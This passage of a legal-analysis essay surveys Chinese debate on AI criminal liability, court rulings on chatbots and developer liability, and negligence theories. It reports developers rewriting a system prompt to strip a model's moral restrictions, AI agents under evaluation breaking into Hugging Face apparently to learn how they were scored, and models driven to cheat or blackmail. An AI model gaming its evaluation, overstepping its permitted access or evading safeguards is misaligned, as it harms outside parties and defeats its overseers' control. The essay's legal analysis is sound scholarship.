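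Liu Xianquan begins by asking whom lawyers should believe about the dangers of AI. Hawking had warned that AI might redesign itself ever faster and replace humans, who evolve too slowly to compete. Liu sees no reason to doubt an eminent physicist on a scientific matter. Robin Li, the head of the technology company Baidu, said in 2018 that AI could not threaten human safety, but Liu gives his view less weight because business leaders want to develop their products without legal restrictions.

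A company's financial interest is a fair reason for caution about its assurances, but Hawking's fame in physics did not make him an authority on AI. Liu Xianquan also admits that some scientists disagreed with Hawking. He then argues from the consequences of being wrong: lawyers who prepare for strong AI that never comes will have worried for nothing but done no harm, whereas if it comes and they have not prepared, they will have no time to act. He adds that technology moves quickly while criminal legislation takes years, so by the time strong AI exists, humans may no longer be able to control it.

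Liu Yanhong thinks this reasoning would justify almost anything. She asks whether lawyers should also write rules for aliens, or for Iron Man in case genetic engineering makes him real. She argues that even scientists cannot say when strong AI will arrive, and that an unused law wastes resources. China's great early emperors, she says, however imaginative, passed no laws on drunk driving because their age had no need of them.

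The comparison with aliens is unfair, because engineers are working to make AI more capable and nobody is building aliens. Not knowing when something will arrive is also a poor reason to ignore it. But Liu Yanhong is right that preparation takes scholars' limited time away from other problems. She complains that they have still not worked out how to attribute wrongdoing to individual people.

Liu Xianquan also draws heavily on films to describe strong AI. He cites the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* and the machines in *I, Robot* that lock people in their homes to protect them. He concedes that these are fantasies, but says technology has often turned fantasy into reality. The philosopher Xu Yingjin, in *阐释的偏差*, argues that such films give the public a false idea of AI and cause needless panic. The films can illustrate what Liu Xianquan means by strong AI, but they are not evidence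 that it will be developed.

Liu Yanhong's last objection is that a being more intelligent than humans, with a will of its own, would not accept rules that today's lawyers had written for it. By then, she says, AI might be thinking about how to make laws for people. Like Liu Renwen's doubt that humans could destroy a machine beyond their control, this objection is a serious problem for Liu Xianquan where he relies on Hawking. It is less serious for his definition of strong AI, which requires an independent will but not superhuman power, because humans might well be able to confine or delete a machine with a will but only ordinary abilities.

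If the danger is a machine too powerful to punish, humans have to regulate developers before anyone builds it. Liu Xianquan proposes such regulation for weak AI. He wants legislators to set standards for research and development, and to examine developers' qualifications and what they plan to build. These rules are useful now, even if strong AI never arrives. His argument against delay supports them better than it supports penalties for robots.

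Shi Guanbin is in no hurry to give AI civil status but wants scholars to develop the theory now, in case legislators need it later. Sun Jianwei (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*, takes a similar view of research on law and digital technology in general. Sun is deputy editor of 东方法学, the journal that published Liu Yanhong's critique, and quotes her remark that law is neither metaphysics nor science fiction. Sun agrees that the field has produced many repetitive articles that list a new technology's supposed risks and add recommendations nobody can use. But Sun thinks banning speculation would be an overreaction, and expects debate to gradually separate the real problems from the false ones.

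Liu Yanhong had warned that lawyers who rushed into AI would abandon it at its next setback. Sun's figures show no such retreat. Digital law, which Sun defines broadly enough to include personal data and blockchain, made up 8.9% of the law articles in China's leading journals in 2016, 16.2% in 2019 and 23.4% in 2024. Sun notes, however, that more articles did not guarantee better ones.

By 2026 even superintelligence had become a policy topic, and Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) wrote a Fudan University report on its risks, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*. The argument about timing has also spread to AI legislation as a whole. Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题*, thinks conditions are not yet fully ripe for a single AI law, partly because the law can respond to technology only late and to a limited extent. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the journal 二十一世紀, starts from China's stated intention to proceed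 with drafting AI legislation and warns legislators not to let anxiety about risk dictate its content.

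## Where has Chinese criminal law gone since 2020?

Chinese law still punishes only people and units. In late 2025, Wu Yisen took it as given that legislators had not recognised AI as a criminal subject. China has no general AI statute either, although it intends to draft one.

In *中國人工智能立法*, Sun Xiaoxia argues that a machine should not become a full subject of responsibility merely because it is highly capable. The law ties responsibility to understanding, judgement and control, so developers, deployers or users should be held responsible in most cases. A future law might give highly autonomous systems limited legal personality, but only to allocate blame and risk. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) report in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* that the Model AI Law 3.0, a draft by scholars, defines a user of AI as an individual or an organisation. Under that definition, one AI system could not be the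 legal user of another.

### What the courts have decided

The clearest ruling on AI's legal standing comes from a civil case. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions page, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

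Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026) report in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* that the court dismissed the claim. It held that AI is not a civil subject and so cannot make a binding promise or act as the company's messenger or agent. It also found that the company had not used the chatbot to express any intention of its own, and that nobody could reasonably rely on a promise generated at random.

The court then asked whether the company was at fault. It declined to apply strict product liability, partly because a provider cannot sufficiently foresee and control what the model will generate. A provider must strictly screen out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and take the industry's usual steps to improve accuracy. This company had displayed warnings and used document retrieval to support the model's answers, so it was not negligent. In a comment on the case, the civil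 lawyer Cheng Xiao writes that a provider breaches its duty on illegal content as soon as such content appears, whereas its duty on accuracy requires only reasonable effort.

The ruling was not about crime, but it supports one of Liu Renwen's objections to AI offenders, that civil law had not recognised AI as a legal subject. The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of model cases, takes the same position on copyright, stating that only people and organisations can be authors.

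Criminal courts have begun to convict developers for what their systems produce. The best-known case concerns AlienChat, a companion app that two developers and others launched in Shanghai in 2023. They connected it to a language model from abroad and rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that govern the model's behaviour, to get past its moral restrictions. The app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and took in more than 3.6 million yuan. Police examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 as obscene, according to *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (Yangtse Evening Post, 2026).

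In September 2025 the trial court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months for making obscene material for profit. Their first appeal hearing, in January 2026, was adjourned for expert opinions on the technology (South China Morning Post, *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to making and disseminating obscene material for profit but upheld the sentences.

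A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, gave fuller reasons in a similar case, which Legal Daily (2026) describes in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑*. A former AI programmer at a large games company and five others had modified a model to write erotic chats and draw pictures for paying users. It produced more than 370,000 still images but earned them only about 170,000 yuan. The defendants argued that users chose the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that the defendants had built the framework within which users acted and had substantial control over the output. It therefore held that they had made the images, and gave them sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

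The trial judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said that "technological neutrality" was not a defence, and that developers are still the makers of content even when an AI system generated it. Zhu also thought sentences should take into account how easily AI inflates quantities, since one click can produce a batch of pictures.

The Hangzhou court stressed how little control providers have over a model's output, while the Yuyao court stressed how much control the defendants had. These findings are compatible, because the Yuyao defendants could not predict each picture but had designed the service to produce pictures of that kind. Both camps would convict them, since a system that does what its developers want is a tool under either theory. Cases are more difficult when a machine causes harm that its developers did not want. *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* (Li, 2026)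 reports that Wang Jiangqiao of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court has outlined rules of "layered liability" for robots in factories and warehouses.

### Liu Xianquan after ChatGPT

Liu Xianquan returned to the question of whether AI can be criminally responsible in *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (2024), an article on generative AI and criminal capacity. He still classes ChatGPT and similar systems as weak AI, but he denies that lacking a human brain rules them out as criminal subjects. He also repeats his earlier replies to objections about life and penalties. He expects generative AI to change both what can count as a criminal subject and how responsibility is divided.

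Liu Xianquan has added an argument about free will that borrows from Immanuel Kant. Natural laws determine events from outside, whereas a free being gives itself moral laws. Liu suggests that generative AI, like humans, may be subject to both. He infers that it may have free will and so could meet the most essential condition for criminal responsibility.

This adds little to his case, because his critics' question about norms was already whether a machine can give itself a moral law or only reproduces moral language from its training. If we don't know the answer, we don't know whether his conclusion about free will is right either. The article also blurs his categories, since weak AI in his earlier scheme could never be guilty. His position is most consistent if read as a claim about what generative AI may become.

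His later work is more practical. In his 2025 article on privacy, he proposes a separate offence of violating citizens' privacy and asks for clearer standards on when platforms and technology providers are negligent in their management. His 2026 article on market manipulation deals with trading systems that make some decisions themselves. He accepts that their behaviour may no longer depend entirely on human intentions, but looks for criminal intent only in the people behind them.

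He proposes that investigators first compare the trades with normal market behaviour. If the trades look abnormal, investigators should examine the algorithm for functions meant to disturb the market, settings that go beyond reasonable hedging, and ways in which humans could intervene. A trader whose program contains a component for generating misleading signals has intent, and cannot deny it by arguing that the program chose the particular trades. This test does not help where the designers built in no such features and the system found a harmful strategy by itself. He raises that possibility when he warns that AI may keep inventing ways to evade market regulators.

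### Negligence and the responsibility gap

In *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向*, Chu Chencheng (2018) illustrates the responsibility gap with a case that German scholars discuss. A man driving beside the Rhine in thick fog followed his navigation system's instruction to turn right. There was no bridge, only a ferry crossing, and he and his passenger drowned. If the system was ordinary, its maker could have foreseen such an error in fog and programmed against it, and so may be guilty of negligence. If the system had kept learning after it left the factory and had reached the instruction by itself, it is much harder to say that the maker should have foreseen the error.

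Chu describes two German responses. Eric Hilgendorf argues that legal concepts such as action and responsibility have changed before and could extend to robots. Susanne Beck and Jan Joerden would keep criminal law for humans and adjust existing doctrine. Chu worries that the second approach could make far too many developers criminals. Chu would keep negligence narrow to protect technological development, and accept the resulting gap in liability.

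Under Zhou Guangquan's 2026 theory, designers need to foresee only a low and fairly indefinite danger. Zhou intends this as a middle standard, because designers of learning systems would almost never be guilty if the law required them to foresee the particular accident, and almost always guilty if a vague unease that something might go wrong were enough. Designers must also gather information about a system's risks and plan in advance how to remove them. A court would ask whether the plan was reasonable and systematic, given the technology of the time. Zhou also limits punishment through the doctrine of permitted risk, which tolerates the dangers of socially useful activities, and the principle of reliance, which lets people assume that others will behave properly.

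Under this approach, the maker of the Rhine navigation system would not escape liability merely because the device had learned, since any designer of such a device can foresee in general terms that it might send a car into water. But Zhou only narrows the gap, because a maker who had planned carefully and still missed the fault would not be guilty.

Wei Chao (2024), in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, is stricter with the makers of self-driving cars. Wei argues that users can rely on the car to obey traffic rules and so are not liable for accidents caused by defective design. The manufacturer is liable if it breached its duty of care and created a risk that the law does not permit. It cannot plead that its algorithm is a "black box", meaning that nobody can trace how it reached a decision, because negligence does not require foresight of the exact chain of events. Wei is right on this point, since a driver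 who speeds through a town is negligent even without knowing whom the car will hit. Prosecutors would still have to prove the breach of duty, and an opaque algorithm makes that harder.

A manufacturer's duties may also continue after the sale. Huang Chenchen (2020), in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任*, notes that the maker of an AI product often stays connected to it through a central server. A company that can repair or disable a dangerous product remotely should have to do so, and may be criminally liable if it does not. Huang exempts makers if nobody could have detected the defect with the technology of the time, or if customers kept using the product despite a warning. The first exemption leaves part of the gap open, but only until the maker learns of the defect.

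All these proposals are subject to the rule that negligence is a crime only where a statute says so. *生成式人工智能的刑法规制问题研究* (2024), an article on generative AI, finds that three of China's cybercrime provisions do not fit the companies that provide such systems. It recommends holding providers liable for negligence and asks legislators to provide a clear basis for this.

### Compliance duties

Yu Chong's 2019 proposal would make companies control these risks internally and reward them for doing so. Yu's compliance programme would begin with an analysis of the company's particular risks and set internal procedures to deal with them. Senior managers would have to take part, and independent staff would have to supervise it. If a crime occurred anyway, an effective programme could reduce the company's punishment or exclude its guilt. A company that knew of wrongdoing and could have prevented the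 harm but did nothing might be guilty by omission.

Yu cites the existing offence of refusing to carry out network security duties as a precedent, but it is a limited one. The offence applies only when a provider has refused a regulator's order to correct a failure, and it is one of the three provisions that the 2024 article on generative AI describes as unsuitable.

Yu's scheme also assumes that companies can make their algorithms explainable. Mei Xiaying doubts they can, arguing that current ideas of transparency, accountability and explainability will not form a coherent theory until researchers can open the black box. Yu concedes that a compliance programme cannot cover what is beyond a company's control. The scheme therefore works best against carelessness that shows up in records, such as defective training data or a skipped risk assessment.

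### Treating the machine as a dangerous thing

Liu Renwen also looks for human fault first. In one of his examples, an AI surgeon develops a mechanical error while replacing a hip, and the doctor who should have been supervising fails to step in and finish the operation. The patient needs a second operation, and the doctor is guilty of negligence. Liu Renwen turns to security measures for harm that no human could reasonably have prevented.

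The idea comes from the theory of social defence, which justifies state action by the danger a person presents, not by guilt. Huang Yunbo, one of the scholars who had dismissed forecasts about strong AI as guesswork, extended the theory to technology, so that the state could apply technical measures to any AI system that had caused harm or presented a danger. Liu Renwen classes such measures as measures against things, which the state already uses on objects that invite crime or remain dangerous after one.

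The proposal contains little about the machine's owner. Zhou Mingchuan objects to deletion as a punishment because it restricts the owner's property, and the same objection applies here. An innocent company could lose a valuable system, so it would need a chance to challenge the expert evidence, and perhaps a right to compensation. The measure also would not help victims who want somebody held responsible.

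### An actor without guilt

Wu Yisen proposes a middle position between the two older camps, in which a sufficiently autonomous system could count as an actor in a crime without being guilty of it. Wu relies on the social theory of action, which treats conduct as a legal act because of its significance for society rather than the bodily movement involved. Wu also argues that an actor in Chinese criminal law need not be a natural person. For now, the people behind an AI system must bear substitute liability (替代责任) for what it does. Analysing the system's own part in events would help courts decide how much responsibility each person bears.

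Substitute liability is hard to reconcile with the principle that people answer only for their own blameworthy acts. Under that principle, a court cannot convict a developer who took every reasonable precaution, whatever Wu calls the machine. Courts can already convict a careless developer for negligence where a statute allows it. The theory is most useful between these extremes, when several people and an AI system have all contributed to a harm and a court must separate what each of them did.

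### Which camp is larger?

Liu Xianquan has many critics, but they are not necessarily a majority. In a 2019 survey of the field, Yu describes an affirmative camp, a negative camp, and a third group that considers strong AI too remote to discuss, but does not say which was the largest. Wu still treated the two main camps as live positions in 2025.

Several recent writers side with the negative camp. Yang Jianmin (2025), writing on false information in *生成式人工智能对虚假信息犯罪制裁体系的挑战及其应对*, argues that generative AI has too little autonomy for even a limited legal personality to be effective. Zhang, Tie and Zhou (2025), writing on civil liability for self-driving cars, reject legal status for both weak and strong AI. They argue that strong AI that follows machine ethics cannot be a subject, and that strong AI with human emotions should not be one. Mei calls AI's "self-awareness" an illusion. These few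 articles, two of which are not about criminal law, suggest a trend but don't establish how many writers are on each side.

### One incident under each theory

In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that in July about 700 AI agents under evaluation by OpenAI had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They apparently did so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The answers below apply each scholar's general theory to the incident, assuming that Chinese law governed it. They are inferences, not the scholars' own comments.

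Liu Xianquan would first have to decide whether the agents were strong AI, which by his test must go beyond what its developers wanted and have a will of its own. The agents met the first condition, but they may only have been pursuing a high score in an unexpected way. *人工智能意识前沿* (2026), a review from ShanghaiTech University, finds no conclusive evidence that today's large models have conscious experience. It also describes 171 emotion-like internal patterns that Anthropic found in a model, which can drive the model to cheat or blackmail. Behaviour that looks deliberate is therefore weak evidence that an AI has a conscious will.

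Liu Xianquan classed ChatGPT as weak AI in 2024, so he would probably class these agents the same way and look to the people who built and tested them for criminal responsibility. If he found that the agents had a will, they would be joint offenders, and a court could order them deleted or modified. The court would then have to decide whether copies of one model are one offender or many, which his scheme does not cover.

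Liu Yanhong would treat the agents as software and ask whether the testers met their duty of care. Zhou's test for that duty is whether the testers could foresee, in general terms, that agents trained to attack computers might attack the wrong ones, and whether they had a reasonable plan to contain them. The danger seems foreseeable enough, but China's offences of breaking into computer systems require intent, so a court could convict a careless tester only if some other offence covered negligence. Yu would examine the company's risk assessment and monitoring, and would treat failing to act on known warnings more severely than failing to anticipate the attack.

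Liu Renwen's security measures would let the authorities restrict or alter the model without convicting anybody. The authorities would need evidence that the model was likely to attack again, and a court might doubt whether a break-in at a company was the kind of serious harm to people he has in mind.

Wu could treat the agents as participants who had exceeded the agreed plan, if they had the autonomous awareness Wu requires. The testers had planned an evaluation, not an attack on an outside company, so the attack would not count as their intentional crime. A court would then consider whether the testers had been negligent in supervising the agents but, as under Zhou's approach, there would be no suitable offence to charge.
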